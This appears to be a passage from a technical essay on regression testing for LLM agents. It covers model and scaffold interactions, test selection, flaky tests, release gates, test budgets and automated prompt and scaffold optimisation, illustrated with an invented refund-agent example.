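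Only the company that trains a model can use that method. Developers who rent a model must accept the provider's changes, such as the 2023 fall in GPT-4's accuracy on prime numbers. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, a 2024 paper cited by Xu and Wu, lists such updates and models' sensitivity to small prompt changes among the obstacles to regression testing.

Newer models still get worse on some questions while improving on average. Xu and Wu found that GPT-5.5 scored 1.9 points higher than GPT-5.4 on 300 instruction-following prompts, but did reliably better on 34 prompts and reliably worse on 25. In the six comparisons where the total score rose, the newer model did reliably worse on 4.4% to 8.3% of questions. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models often gave mixed results, so these shares may be too high for a set of tests that the old version nearly always passes. Each question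 also took a single reply, so the shares may differ for agents.

The regression rate after a model change can depend on the prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) had models judge how relevant documents were to a search. Moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 led to a regression rate of 4.8% with one prompt and 11.5% with another.

Developers often can't avoid an update. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), a case study of a commercial question-answering system, reports that providers retire models on a cycle of roughly 12 months. *When the Model Retires* (2026) found that in open-source applications, four in five moves away from a retired model happened after the model had stopped answering. By then the shop can no longer run the old version, so it should complete its baseline runs as soon as the provider announces a retirement date.

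### Crossing models with scaffolds

If developers change the model and the prompt in the same release, comparing the old agent with the new one can't show which change caused a regression. They can find out by testing each model, old and new, with each prompt.

Suppose they repaired the kettle refund by adding "Never refund an amount equal to the order number" to the prompt. The old model treats this as a loose hint, while the new model follows it to the letter. On the opposite case with the broken laptop, where order 1899 really did cost $1,899, they get these invented success rates:

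| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 98% | 95% |
| New model | 98% | 40% |

A comparison of the first version with the last shows a fall from 98% to 40%, and the developers might blame the new model. But the new model does as well as the old one with the old prompt. The new prompt costs 3 points with the old model and 58 with the new one, and the difference between those effects is the interaction:

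(40 − 98) − (95 − 98) = −55 points

Without an interaction, the last combination would have scored about 95%. If the new model also refunds the kettle correctly with the old prompt, the developers can delete the sentence.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues recommend keeping the task order, environment, check, model settings and stopping rules the same across the four combinations. Measuring the interaction between model and prompt takes about four times as many runs in total as comparing two versions with the same precision. If the shop only needs to decide on a release, it can skip the old model with the new prompt and compare the new model, with each prompt, against the current version.

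Hassanzadeh Aliabadi similarly replayed the tasks from five old failures, each with and without its fix. Claude Sonnet 5.5 finished four of the tasks, and in three of those the failure didn't occur even without the fix. But he ran each condition only three times, too few to rule out a failure as common as the shop's.

The effect of changing the whole scaffold can depend heavily on the model. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran 63 command-line tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4. Claude Opus 5 solved 36 with the OpenHands scaffold but only 19 with a leaner one called Pi, while GPT-6 Astra solved 31 with OpenHands and 38 with Pi. This seems to be partly because Pi sets no default time limit on commands. On two of the study's benchmarks, 34 runs with Pi hung on a command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra set its own limits on most commands.

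Li and colleagues scored one run per task and singled out this contrast as especially clear. GPT-6 Astra's gain of seven tasks could be luck. The interaction of 38 percentage points is harder to attribute to luck, since it is about three times its standard error if the runs are independent.

Other studies found that scaffolds matter less. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models with three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. But one model scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower with Pi than with the other two scaffolds. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found nearly eight times as much variance between scaffolds as between models, but they had chosen models that scored similarly and scaffolds that ranged from minimal to elaborate. Some of the ranking changes they report come from a difference of one run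 in 200.

Successive releases of one scaffold usually differ much less than separate products do. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent, with the same Qwen model on 50 tasks with two runs each. The success rate varied between 23% and 39% with no significant trend.

Some of this variation is noise. About 6 of the 50 tasks changed result between two runs of the same release. At that rate, chance alone would produce a gap of roughly 10 points between the best and worst of 35 identical releases. The actual gap was 16 points, so some releases were probably better than others.

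Token use changed more clearly. The first nine releases used an average of 391,000 tokens per task, and the latest used nearly 668,000. One release used 52% more tokens than the one before it but solved the same share of tasks. Its changes to the search tools and the handling of tool output had passed all the project's automated tests. The shop should therefore record each run's token count and tool calls as well as its verdict.

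### The decline of Claude Code in spring 2026

In March and April 2026, users complained that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had become worse. Fortune (2026) reported that several had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at AMD had called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks". In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the models and said that the API and the software that runs the models were unaffected.

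| Change | Dates | Effect | Tests and reviews beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the agent less intelligent | Internal tests showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits |
| Removal of old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug removed it again at every later turn, so the agent became forgetful and repetitive | Human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by staff all missed the bug |
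| A prompt limit of 25 words between tool calls and 100 in most final replies | 16 to 20 April | Worse coding | Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression |

The tests had detected the effect of the lower reasoning effort, but Anthropic judged that the shorter waits were worth it, then changed its mind after hearing from users. The memory bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce, and finding the cause took over a week. A regression test for this bug would have to leave a session idle, or move its clock forward, and then check several turns after the user returns.

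Anthropic found the problem with the word limits by running a broader set of evaluations while removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company does not give the number of tasks or runs. With enough evaluations, some scores will fall by chance, but a drop on both models makes chance a less likely explanation. Anthropic added the limits because Opus 4.7 tended to write too much, but they also applied to users of older models.

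Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. At first, Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's use reproduced the problems. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, restrict model-specific instructions to the model they are meant for, and have more staff use the public version. It also tested its automated code reviewer on the memory bug. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not. The company says specific, reproducible examples from users made it possible to find and fix the problems.

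## Running and pruning a growing set of tests

If every incident adds a test, the shop may have 200 tests after a year or two, and running each one 20 times takes 4,000 runs. If the developers propose 50 changes a week and a run costs $0.10 (both figures are invented), testing every change this way would cost $20,000 a week.

Developers of ordinary software have dealt with growing sets of tests for decades. *Regression Testing Minimisation, Selection and Prioritisation* (Yoo and Harman, 2012) surveys three ways to reduce the work. Developers can run only the tests that a change might affect, run the most useful tests first, or remove tests that add nothing to the others.

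### Selecting the tests that a change could affect

For a conventional program, developers can record which lines of code each test executes, and after a change run only the tests that execute the changed lines. Researchers call this selection "safe" if it never leaves out such a test. Memon, Gao and colleagues (2017) found in *Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing* that tests more than ten dependency steps from the changed code hardly ever broke, where each step links a piece of code to another piece that it uses.

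Safe selection assumes that nothing except the code changes between two runs of a test. Yoo and Harman note that even the researchers who stated this assumption admitted it was not always practical. The assumption fails for any agent whose model's replies vary between runs.

Prompts are a bigger obstacle. The model reads the whole system prompt at every call, so a new sentence about photographs could change how it handles refunds. In effect, every test executes the changed line, and safe selection chooses all 200 tests. Selection still works for some other changes:

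| What changed | Tests it could affect |
|---|---|
| The model or the system prompt | All |
| A tool's name, description or arguments | All, because the model reads them at every call |
| The code inside a tool | Tests whose runs call that tool |
| The rules for retries | Tests in which a call fails or is slow |
| A check | Tests that use it, and stored results may be enough to score them again |

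An agent may call a tool in some runs of a test and not in others, so developers need several traces of each test to see which tests use the tool. Even 20 traces may be too few, because if the agent calls the tool in 5% of a test's runs, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 traces contains a call to it.

### Predicting which tests will fail

Large companies also use machine learning to choose tests. *Probabilistic Flakiness* (Facebook, 2020) mentions a system the company built to predict which tests to run for a given code change. *Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction* (Kondareddy, Azad and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that scores each test by how likely it is to have just broken, based on factors such as its past failures and its distance from the changed files. Google runs the highest-scoring tests about every 20 minutes, and still runs every affected test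 in a slower cycle to catch what the predictions miss.

In three months of data, running the top-scoring 25% of tests found 85% of the changes that broke something. The median time to detect a break fell from 107 minutes to 37. Running a random 25% found 56% of the bad changes, probably because a bad change often breaks several tests and one failure is enough to reveal it.

The prediction model would be hard to reproduce for an agent, because Google's data contained about 20,000 separate breakages, while the shop might have 40 known failures. Distance from the changed files doesn't help after a prompt edit, because every test is equally close. *Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* (2025) has the same limitation, because it also relies on the relation between tests and changed files.

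A random sample of tests is still useful after the agent changes, because it can catch broad damage quickly. If a prompt edit makes 10 of the shop's 200 tests fail every time, a random 50 tests will include at least one of those 10 about 95% of the time. If the edit breaks only one test, the chance is 25%, so the full set is still needed to catch narrower damage.

### Running the most useful tests first

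A simple way to order tests is to start with those that have failed most often. *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data* (2026) notes that past failures are an effective guide but cannot identify a test that is about to fail for the first time. Memon and colleagues couldn't start with recently failed tests at Google, because they would mostly have rerun flaky tests, which can pass or fail on the same code.

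The shop has more reason to use this order, since a test that fails in only some runs may be detecting a real fault in the agent. It should still run the tests for severe harm first, even if the agent has passed them for months. The order saves money only if the developers act on early results. If a new prompt makes the agent overpay refunds in the first five tests, they can reject the prompt without paying to run the other 195.

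### Removing tests that seem redundant

Most tests find nothing in a given month. Memon and colleagues followed 5.56 million Google test targets (each a single test or a group of tests run together) for a month in 2016. Excluding flaky targets, 68,466 (1.23%) changed between passing and failing. Google reported in a 2017 slide deck that 96% of code changes altered no test result.

Deleting tests that rarely fail is risky because nobody knows in advance which ones will be needed next month. Studies of ordinary software disagree about how much fault detection is lost when tests are removed. The researchers usually looked for a smaller set of tests that still covered the same parts of the code. Yoo and Harman describe a study of ten Unix programs in which the most thorough sets shrank by 44% on average and lost only 1.45% of their ability to detect faults. In another study, which used a standard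 group of benchmark programs, more than half of 1,000 reduced sets lost over 50% of that ability, and some lost all of it.

The two studies used different programs, tests and faults. Fewer than a quarter of the tests could detect any given fault in the second study, but this was true of only 41% of the faults in the first. Yoo and Harman conclude that it is very hard to give a general answer. The second result seems the better warning for a company that builds tests from rare incidents, because few of its other tests are likely to catch the same failure.

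Code coverage is also a poor measure of redundancy for agents. The kettle test and the opposite case with the $1,899 laptop both look up an order and pay a refund, so they run the same code. A pruning program based only on coverage would delete one of them. Depending on which it deleted, the shop would lose its protection against either refunds of the order number or a crude limit on large refunds. Developers should compare what each test would catch, and run tests that rarely fail less often before considering deletion.

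### When flakiness is the failure being measured

Flaky tests are a large expense for software companies. *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) reported that about 1.5% of Google's test runs gave a flaky result and that almost 16% of its tests were flaky to some degree. Flaky tests were involved in 84% of changes from pass to fail. Engineers introduced flaky tests about as fast as they fixed them, and Google said it used 2% to 16% of its computing resources to rerun them.

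Flaky tests often fail because of a slow server, an unlucky order of operations or some other problem in the test environment. Google found in 2017 that larger tests were much more likely to be flaky, which is a concern for agent tests that start a full copy of an online shop.

Facebook assumes that every test is flaky to some extent and estimates how much. Its model gives each test two numbers. The first, b, is the probability that the code or an outside service is in a state that makes the test fail every time. The second, f, is the probability that the test fails when nothing of that kind is wrong, and this is the flakiness score. If Facebook retries each failed test once, there are three possible results:

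- The test passes at once, with probability (1 − b)(1 − f).
- It fails and then passes, with probability (1 − b) × f × (1 − f).
- It fails twice, with probability b + (1 − b) × f².

Facebook estimates b and f from a test's recent results, without extra runs. A reliable test that fails for a day because somebody broke a configuration file still gets a flakiness score close to zero.

The refund test would score about 0.30 on the unrepaired agent, which is the agent's own failure rate and not a fault in the test. The same score would be terrible for an ordinary test. Facebook sends a ticket to the owner of a test that is becoming flakier, and stops selecting the test to check code changes if it gets much worse or the owner doesn't repair it in time.

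Automatic retries would hide the problem. Google's engineers can mark a test as flaky, so that it reports a failure only if it fails three times in a row. The refund test would then report a failure 2.7% of the time (0.3³). Google also quarantines very flaky tests, so that they no longer hold up a release, and files a bug report. Micco warns that quarantining a test can mask a real bug. In the shop, the agent's wrong refunds would get the refund test quarantined, and the test would no longer hold up a release.

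Facebook observed that engineers trust a test when it passes and take a failure as a reason to rerun it. For an agent, a failure is usually more informative than a pass, because one failure proves that the agent can make the mistake, provided the check is right and the environment worked. A single pass is weak evidence that the agent won't make it.

Agent tests can still be flaky in the ordinary sense, so developers need to distinguish failures caused by the model from those caused by the environment or the check. They can apply the check to the same stored result several times to see whether the outcome changes. They can also run the reference solution 100 times. It contains no model, so any failure comes from the environment or the check. Facebook similarly compares a test with the simplest possible test in the same framework. The simplest tests fail well below 1% of the time for small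 pieces of code, but up to 10% of the time in some frameworks that test a whole product.

If the refund test's reference solution fails twice in 100 runs, the test copy of the shop probably accounts for about 2 percentage points of the agent's 30% failure rate. Developers can reasonably retry runs that failed for an identified outside reason, such as a sandbox that didn't start. They should count those runs separately and decide which errors qualify before they see the results. They should not retry a run because of a slow payment in the test for double refunds, because the slow payment is part of that test.

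The best time to look for faults in a test is when somebody adds it. *A Large-Scale Longitudinal Study of Flaky Tests* (Lam, Winter and colleagues, 2020) traced 245 flaky tests in 55 Java projects and found that 184 (75%) were flaky from the start. Checking tests when developers add or edit them would have caught 85%. The other 15% became flaky because of changes elsewhere, such as in the program or a software library. Lam and colleagues report that Mozilla runs each new or edited test 10 times by default, then 5 more times in fresh environments.

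Running a new test repeatedly makes even more sense for an agent, because developers already need those runs to measure the original failure rate. But the share of tests that become unreliable later is probably higher than 15%, because any prompt edit or model update can change the result of an unchanged test.

### A gate that good releases fail

Many teams release a new version only if every test passes. Suppose the shop has 50 tests, and an acceptable version of the agent passes each of them 98% of the time. If the results are independent, the chance that all 50 pass is

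0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

The shop would therefore block 64% of acceptable releases. With 200 tests, it would block 98%. For all 50 tests to pass together 95% of the time, the agent would need to pass each one about 99.9% of the time. Micco describes the same problem at Google, where an average project has about 1,000 tests and a flaky rate of 1.5% would produce about 15 failures per release. He warns that developers who see many false alarms start to ignore real ones.

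A better rule should let acceptable versions through and still catch a real decline. The table compares five rules for the 50 tests. The last column gives the chance that each rule flags a given test whose pass rate has fallen from 98% to 70%.

| Rule | Total runs | Acceptable releases blocked | Decline caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run each test once and block on any failure | 50 | 64% | 30% |
| Run each once, retry a failure, and block if the retry fails too | 51 | 2% | 9% |
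| Run each once, run a failed test 20 more times, and block if 3 of those fail | 70 | 0.7% | 29% |
| Run each 5 times, run any test with a failure 20 more times, and block if 3 of those fail | About 350 | 3% | 80% |
| Run each 20 times and block if a test fails 4 times | 1,000 | 3% | 89% |

The usual retry nearly eliminates false alarms, but it misses the decline 91% of the time. Extra runs after a failure work much better than a single retry because they measure the failure rate instead of giving the agent a second chance. But the third rule still misses most declines, because it adds no runs when the first one happens to pass. The fourth rule is the best choice here because it catches nearly as many declines as the last one with about a third of the runs.

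Different tests need different thresholds. The few tests for severe harm should block a release after a single failure, at least until someone has read the trace. This works only if acceptable versions almost never fail these tests, which usually requires a rule enforced outside the model.

### An illustrative budget

Suppose 5 of the shop's 200 tests cover severe harm. The shop could divide its runs as follows, again at an invented $0.10 per run:

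| When | What runs | Runs per week | Cost per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 50 proposed changes | The 5 severe tests 5 times each, and 45 others chosen at random once each | 3,500 | $350 |
| Every night | All 200 tests 5 times each, and 20 more runs of any test with a failure | 9,700 | $970 |
| Weekly release | The 5 severe tests 299 times each, and the other 195 tests 20 times each | 5,400 | $540 |
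| Total | | 18,600 | $1,860 |

This is less than a tenth of the $20,000 it costs to run every test 20 times on every change. The drawback is that the developers may not notice a narrow regression until the next morning.

When the shop tests a proposed change, one failure among the 45 random tests is normal and shouldn't block the change. Four or more would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, so they are a good reason to stop and investigate. With the 3-in-20 rule, the nightly runs would produce about one false alarm a week if every test had a 98% pass rate. The nightly runs also catch changes the shop didn't make, such as an unannounced model update. The 299 runs of each severe test are enough to rule out a 1% failure rate if they all pass.

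Somebody also has to read the traces of failed runs, and their time may cost more than the runs. If a team can't keep up with the alarms from 200 tests, it should run the tests less often or raise some alarm thresholds before developers start ignoring the alarms.

### Rewriting, merging and retiring tests

Yoo and Harman list three ways for a test to become obsolete. The expected result may no longer be right, the program may have changed so that the test no longer checks what it was written to check, or the test may no longer add to code coverage. The first two apply to agents, but coverage is a weak reason to retire an agent test, as the kettle and laptop examples show.

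A test needs rewriting when the policy changes but the situation still occurs. Suppose the shop starts requiring a photograph for broken items over $30 instead of $50. The kettle cost $39, and the simulated customer has no photograph to send, so an agent that correctly asks for one will now fail the test. When the real policy changes, the developers should update the copy in the test and give the simulated customer a photograph. They should then measure the agent's failure rate again, since the old results came from a different test.

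Two tests are worth merging if they have the same cause and the same check. For example, two of the shop's customers complained that they received a dollar amount equal to their order number. The shop can keep both requests as variants of one test and run each 10 times. This takes as many runs as testing one request 20 times, and it covers more of what customers write. The laptop case should stay separate because it checks for the opposite mistake.

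Developers can retire a test when the failure it checks for has become impossible or no longer matters. For example, if the refund tool stops accepting an amount and always pays the order's price, the model can no longer send the wrong amount. Before retiring the test, the developers should check whether the model could make the same mistake elsewhere, such as in a tool for partial refunds. A year of passing runs is a reason to run a test less often, but not to retire it, because the next model may bring the failure back. When developers retire a test, they should keep it on file with the date, the reason and a link to the incident.

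The reference solution also helps identify tests that need attention. If it passed last month and now fails every time, something other than the model has changed. Running it after every change to the tools or the test copy takes very little time or money.

### Who should own a test

Each test needs a named owner, preferably a team, so that it still has one if the developer who wrote it leaves. The team responsible for refunds could own the refund test. A support manager should approve that test's expected result, because it states the shop's policy. If a developer wants to relax a check so that her own repair passes, someone else should agree first.

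Facebook also relies on declared owners, who have a reason to repair a neglected test because Facebook threatens to stop using it. That incentive works because test authors at Facebook need their tests to protect their code from other people's changes. It could backfire with an agent, because a team under pressure to release could get rid of an awkward refund test by ignoring it. A neglected test for severe harm should therefore keep blocking releases until its owner repairs it or a manager agrees in writing to retire it.

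## Using failures to change prompts, tools and scaffold

Once the shop's developers know that the agent refunds the order number in about 30% of runs, they have to decide whether to change the prompt, the refund tool or the rest of the scaffold. The failed traces usually suggest where to start, but different faults can produce similar traces.

### From a kind of failure to a place for the repair

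| What the failed traces have in common | Likely fault | First repair to try |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did something that the instructions could reasonably mean | Unclear instruction | Settle the policy and reword the prompt |
| The agent chose the right tool but put the wrong value in an argument | Ambiguous tool description | Rename or describe the argument |
| A tool carried out a request that could never be right | Missing validation | Reject such requests in code |
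| A fact that the agent needed was missing from the model's input | Lost context | Change what the scaffold retrieves or keeps |
| The agent claimed success without looking at the result | Absent verification | Require a check before the run can end |
| The agent had everything it needed, and no wording or tool design helped | Limit of the model | Use a stronger model, or give the step to code or a person |

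The kettle refund fits two rows. The agent put the wrong value in an argument, and the tool accepted it and paid 124 times the price of the order. The shop may want to repair both faults.

Some researchers classify failures from the start by which part of the system needs repair. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a taxonomy by Greyling that is meant to help engineers find which of four scaffold layers to repair: environment contract, operation skills, action execution or trajectory regulation.

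Developers can't tell what to fix from a broad label such as "incomplete work". In some of the failures that Huang and colleagues grouped, agents transferred a customer to a human and then skipped the required closing steps, which calls for a check at the end of the run. In others, agents kept planning a tool call without making it, and might need a scaffold that prompts them to act.

Developers should be slow to blame the model, even when a failure happens every time. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) asked a small Qwen model who produced the film *Blow Out*. The scaffold searched an encyclopedia twice, but its second query only restated the question, and it never found the producer's page in 128 runs. With a new scaffold that searched for a name found in the first step, the same model reached the page in 125 of 128 runs and answered correctly in 122.

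### Changing one part at a time

A diagnosis is a guess until somebody changes the suspected part and leaves everything else alone. The shop's developers might get these invented results:

| The only change | Wrong refunds in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| The lookup tool lists the price before the order number | 5 |
| The argument "amount" becomes "refund_in_dollars" | 0 |
| A stronger model | 1 |

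Moving the price made no clear difference. Renaming the argument probably helped, according to Fisher's test. The evidence that using the stronger model helped is weaker, especially since the developers tried three changes, which made it more likely that one would appear to help by chance.

If the stronger model helps, that wouldn't prove the failure was a limit of the old model, because the old model also succeeds once the argument has a clear name. Ma and colleagues found that several interventions could each repair the same failed task. A successful repair therefore shows that a change is enough to fix the failure, but doesn't identify a single cause.

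This also complicates the opposite experiment, in which developers make several changes at once and then remove them one by one. If the new name and a new sentence in the prompt are each enough to fix the failure, removing either one makes no difference and both look useless, so developers also need to test each change alone.

Another useful control for a prompt repair is an edit of the same length that is unrelated to the suspected cause. If a sentence about delivery times reduces refund failures as much as a sentence about prices, the developers have probably not understood the failure.

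### Four repairs of the refund failure

The shop is considering four repairs:

- a sentence in the prompt: "Refund the item's price. The order number is not an amount of money."
- the new argument name, "refund_in_dollars"
- a hard limit in the refund tool, which rejects any amount above the order's price
- a confirmation step, in which the tool shows the amount next to the price and waits for approval before it pays

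| Repair | How reliably it prevents the failure | What else it may disturb | After a change of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence in the prompt | Lowers the rate by an amount that only runs can show | Any task, since the model reads the sentence at every call | The new model may ignore it or take it too literally |
| New argument name | Also lowers the rate | Other code that uses the old name; older recordings | A clear name should still help, but needs testing |
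| Hard limit | Stops every refund above the price | Refunds that include postage or compensation | Works the same way |
| Confirmation | Depends on who confirms | Speed; some correct refunds | A model's approval needs testing again |

Adding the sentence to the prompt is the quickest repair, but it has the widest side effects. Anthropic introduced word limits in Claude Code because of one model's habits, and they lowered a coding score on an older model too. The new name is also sent to the model with every call, but it matters only when the agent fills in a refund.

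The hard limit is the only one of the four that works whatever the model outputs, but it still allows some wrong refunds. If order 1450 is for a $2,000 camera, a refund of $1,450 is below the limit and the customer loses $550. When the tool rejects a request, its error message should include the order's price so the agent can correct the amount.

A model that confirms its own refunds may approve its own mistakes. Suppose it catches 80% of the wrong amounts and wrongly cancels 2% of the right ones. The rate of wrong refunds falls from 30% to 6%, but the model also cancels a correct refund in 1.4% of all runs. A person would probably catch more mistakes, but reviewing 400 refunds a week at 30 seconds each would take more than three hours. Someone who approves hundreds of correct refunds may also stop reading them.

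The shop should use the new name and the hard limit together, because the name makes the mistake less common and the limit caps the damage when it still happens. If the name cuts the failure rate to 2%, the shop's 200 complaints a year would lead to about four wrong amounts, and the limit would stop any that exceed the price. A person could confirm the few refunds above, say, $1,000. The shop should add the sentence only if tests show that it reduces the remaining failures.

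### Repairs guided by a failure taxonomy

Cemri and colleagues (2025) tried repairs based on failure categories in teams of agents. They analysed more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks and found 14 kinds of failure, according to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). These fall into three groups, which are poor system design (such as unclear roles), breakdowns between agents, and missing or inadequate verification. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* cites a count of just over 200 traces in which the groups' shares were 42%, 37% and 21% respectively.

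Cemri and colleagues then changed two of the systems. In ChatDev, whose agents play the staff of a software company, they rewrote the role descriptions so that junior agents would respect the senior agents' authority. This raised the share of programming tasks solved from 25.0% to 34.4%. A new workflow that ended only when a senior agent confirmed that the team had dealt with all the review comments raised it to 40.6%. In AG2 with GPT-4, a prompt with a verification section raised accuracy on mathematics problems from about 85% to 90%, while dividing the work between a solver, a coder and a verifier added less than one percentage point.

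The ChatDev gains are weak evidence because the test had only 32 tasks. ChatDev solved 8 before the changes and 13 with the new workflow, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.14 if the runs are treated as independent. Even the better version failed on most tasks. The changes were compared only with the original systems, so the results don't show whether the taxonomy led to better repairs than an experienced developer would have found by reading the traces.

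Later work suggests that some of these systems may need fewer agents rather than better coordination. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* cites a 2026 study by Xu and colleagues in which single agents with the same tools and information often matched or outperformed teams, at much lower cost. A developer should therefore check whether one agent can do the job before repairing the communication between two.

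### How GEPA rewrites prompts

Programs can now do much of the work of reading traces and proposing edits. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a method that improves the prompts of a system and leaves its model and code unchanged. The developer provides tasks, a check that scores each run, and preferably a check that also explains the score in words. For the refund test, "paid $4,821, expected $39" is much more useful than "fail". GEPA then works as follows:

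1. It divides the training tasks into a feedback set, from which it learns, and a validation set, which it uses to compare prompts. It scores the original system on every validation task.
2. It picks one of the versions it has so far, and one prompt within that version.
3. It runs the version on a small batch of feedback tasks and collects the traces, scores and explanations.
4. It gives these and the current prompt to a language model, which works out what went right or wrong and writes a new prompt.
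5. It runs the new version on the same batch. If the average score rises, it keeps the version and scores it on the whole validation set. Otherwise it discards it.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until it has used up its budget of runs, then returns the version with the best average validation score.

In step 2, GEPA sometimes picks a version that doesn't have the highest average. Suppose prompt A succeeds on the kettle, a discounted order and an expired claim, prompt B succeeds only on the laptop, and prompt C succeeds only on the kettle. GEPA drops C, because A does at least as well on every task and better on some. It then picks A three times as often as B, because A has the best score on three tasks and B on one. If it always picked A, it would never build on what B does right with the laptop. In an experiment with four benchmarks, this rule gave an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with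 6.1 for always picking the version with the highest average.

Step 5 filters edits poorly when failures occur only sometimes. If a batch contains three runs and the agent succeeds 70% of the time, an edit with no effect will appear to improve the score about a third of the time. The validation set removes some of these edits, but the final choice still favours versions that scored well on it by luck, so Agrawal and colleagues measured the results on a separate test set for each benchmark.

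The six benchmarks cover questions that require several documents, fact checking, precise formatting instructions, privacy, and two sets of mathematics problems. MIPROv2 is an earlier program that tunes instructions and worked examples together. GRPO is a training method that changes the model's weights. The table gives average test scores.

| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 45.2 | 53.0 |
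| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 48.9 | Not tested |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |
| GEPA, also merging prompts from different versions | 52.4 | 66.4 |

GEPA used between about 1,800 and 7,100 runs per benchmark with Qwen3 8B, while GRPO used 24,000. Most of GEPA's runs went on validation.

The gains behind these averages varied widely. GPT-4.1 Mini's score on the multi-document questions rose from 38 to 69, but Qwen3 8B's score on formatting instructions rose only from 36.9 to 38.6. With merging, Qwen3 8B's formatting score was 28.2, well below the original prompt's score. An automatically chosen prompt can therefore perform worse than the original even after passing validation, so developers should run their full set of tests on it. Most of these benchmarks also use a fixed series of model calls, so the results are weaker evidence about agents that choose their own actions over many steps.

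### A list of lessons instead of a new prompt

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that programs like GEPA favour short prompts and lose useful detail. Its method, ACE, keeps a long list of separate lessons. One model attempts a task and notes which lessons helped or misled it. A second reads the trace and explains what went right or wrong, and a third turns the explanation into a few new or revised lessons. Ordinary code then adds these to the list, removes near-duplicates, and updates counts of how often each lesson was helpful or harmful.

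On AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated apps, the unassisted agent averaged 42.4 over four completion scores. GEPA raised this to 46.4 and ACE to 59.4. Both learned from training tasks and were tested on separate ones with the same DeepSeek model. ACE needed 357 runs to learn, while GEPA needed 1,434. Without the second model and with only one pass through the training tasks, ACE still scored 55.1, so most of the gain came from the other parts of the method.

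ACE scored 57.2 on AppWorld without receiving the correct answers during training, because it could learn from signals such as whether the agent's code ran. It had no comparable signal when labelling financial documents. When it learned from each test case after answering it, without seeing the right answer, it scored 67.3, below the 70.7 of the model alone. The kettle refund would create the same problem, because the payment tool returned "Paid" for a wrong refund. A program that treated "Paid" as success could record that refund as an example to follow, so it needs the result of the refund test instead.

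### Optimising the whole scaffold

Prompt edits can't add a missing search step or make a tool reject a bad request. *SkillOpt-Lite* (2026) argues that once developers have tuned the text, further gains require changes to control flow and tool code. Its method first runs all the training tasks with the original scaffold and collects the traces and errors. A model then inspects them and patches the code over several rounds. A person reviews the starting scaffold because later changes build on it.

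Meta-Harness, which Kim and colleagues studied, gives a coding agent the code, scores and traces of all earlier versions of the scaffold. The agent chooses which of these to read, diagnoses failures, and writes a new version. Meta-Harness then evaluates that version and stores the results for the next round. *AutoSaddler* (2026) extends this approach to scaffolds spread over many files. It keeps a history of patches, the lessons from them, and each patch's effect on individual tasks, so the coding agent can see what an earlier patch broke. It uses separate tasks for training, development and final testing.

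Other programs differ in what they may edit and how they decide whether to keep an edit. According to *HarnessFlow* (2026), PRISM edits prompts and the protective code between the model and its tools, the two places where the shop might fix its refund failure. *EMHO* (2026) describes Self-Harness, which looks for a particular model's weaknesses and keeps a change only after running regression tests. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a program that tunes all the parts together, so it can detect when a gain in one part causes a loss in another.

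Kim and colleagues examined where such gains come from. They chose scaffolds using validation tasks, then ran the original and optimised versions up to 128 times on each test task. On LawBench, where a model predicts criminal charges, the single-attempt success rate rose by 25 percentage points. About 21 of those points came from tasks that the original scaffold had solved at least once in 64 attempts. The optimised scaffold solved 7 tasks that the original never did, but failed every attempt at 4 others that the original had solved.

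That is mostly good news for the shop, because its agent already gets the refund right 70% of the time and the developers want it to do so reliably. The method is less promising for failures that happen every time. On the hard questions of HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require information from several documents, the original scaffold solved 71% at least once in 128 attempts, and the optimised scaffolds solved 71% to 73%. A larger model with the original scaffold solved 78%. On hard AppWorld tasks, optimisation raised the share solved from 83% to between 89% and 92%, at best matching the result of the same model with more reasoning effort. Developers who face a persistent failure should therefore try a stronger model or a higher reasoning setting before they run a long search over scaffolds.

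### When patches pile up

A team that adds a rule to the prompt after every incident soon accumulates many rules, and some may conflict. Huang and colleagues collected 132 failures from a single combination of model and scaffold, and the failures fell into 68 groups. One rule per group would mean 68 rules and 2,278 pairs that might conflict, which is too many to test in practice.

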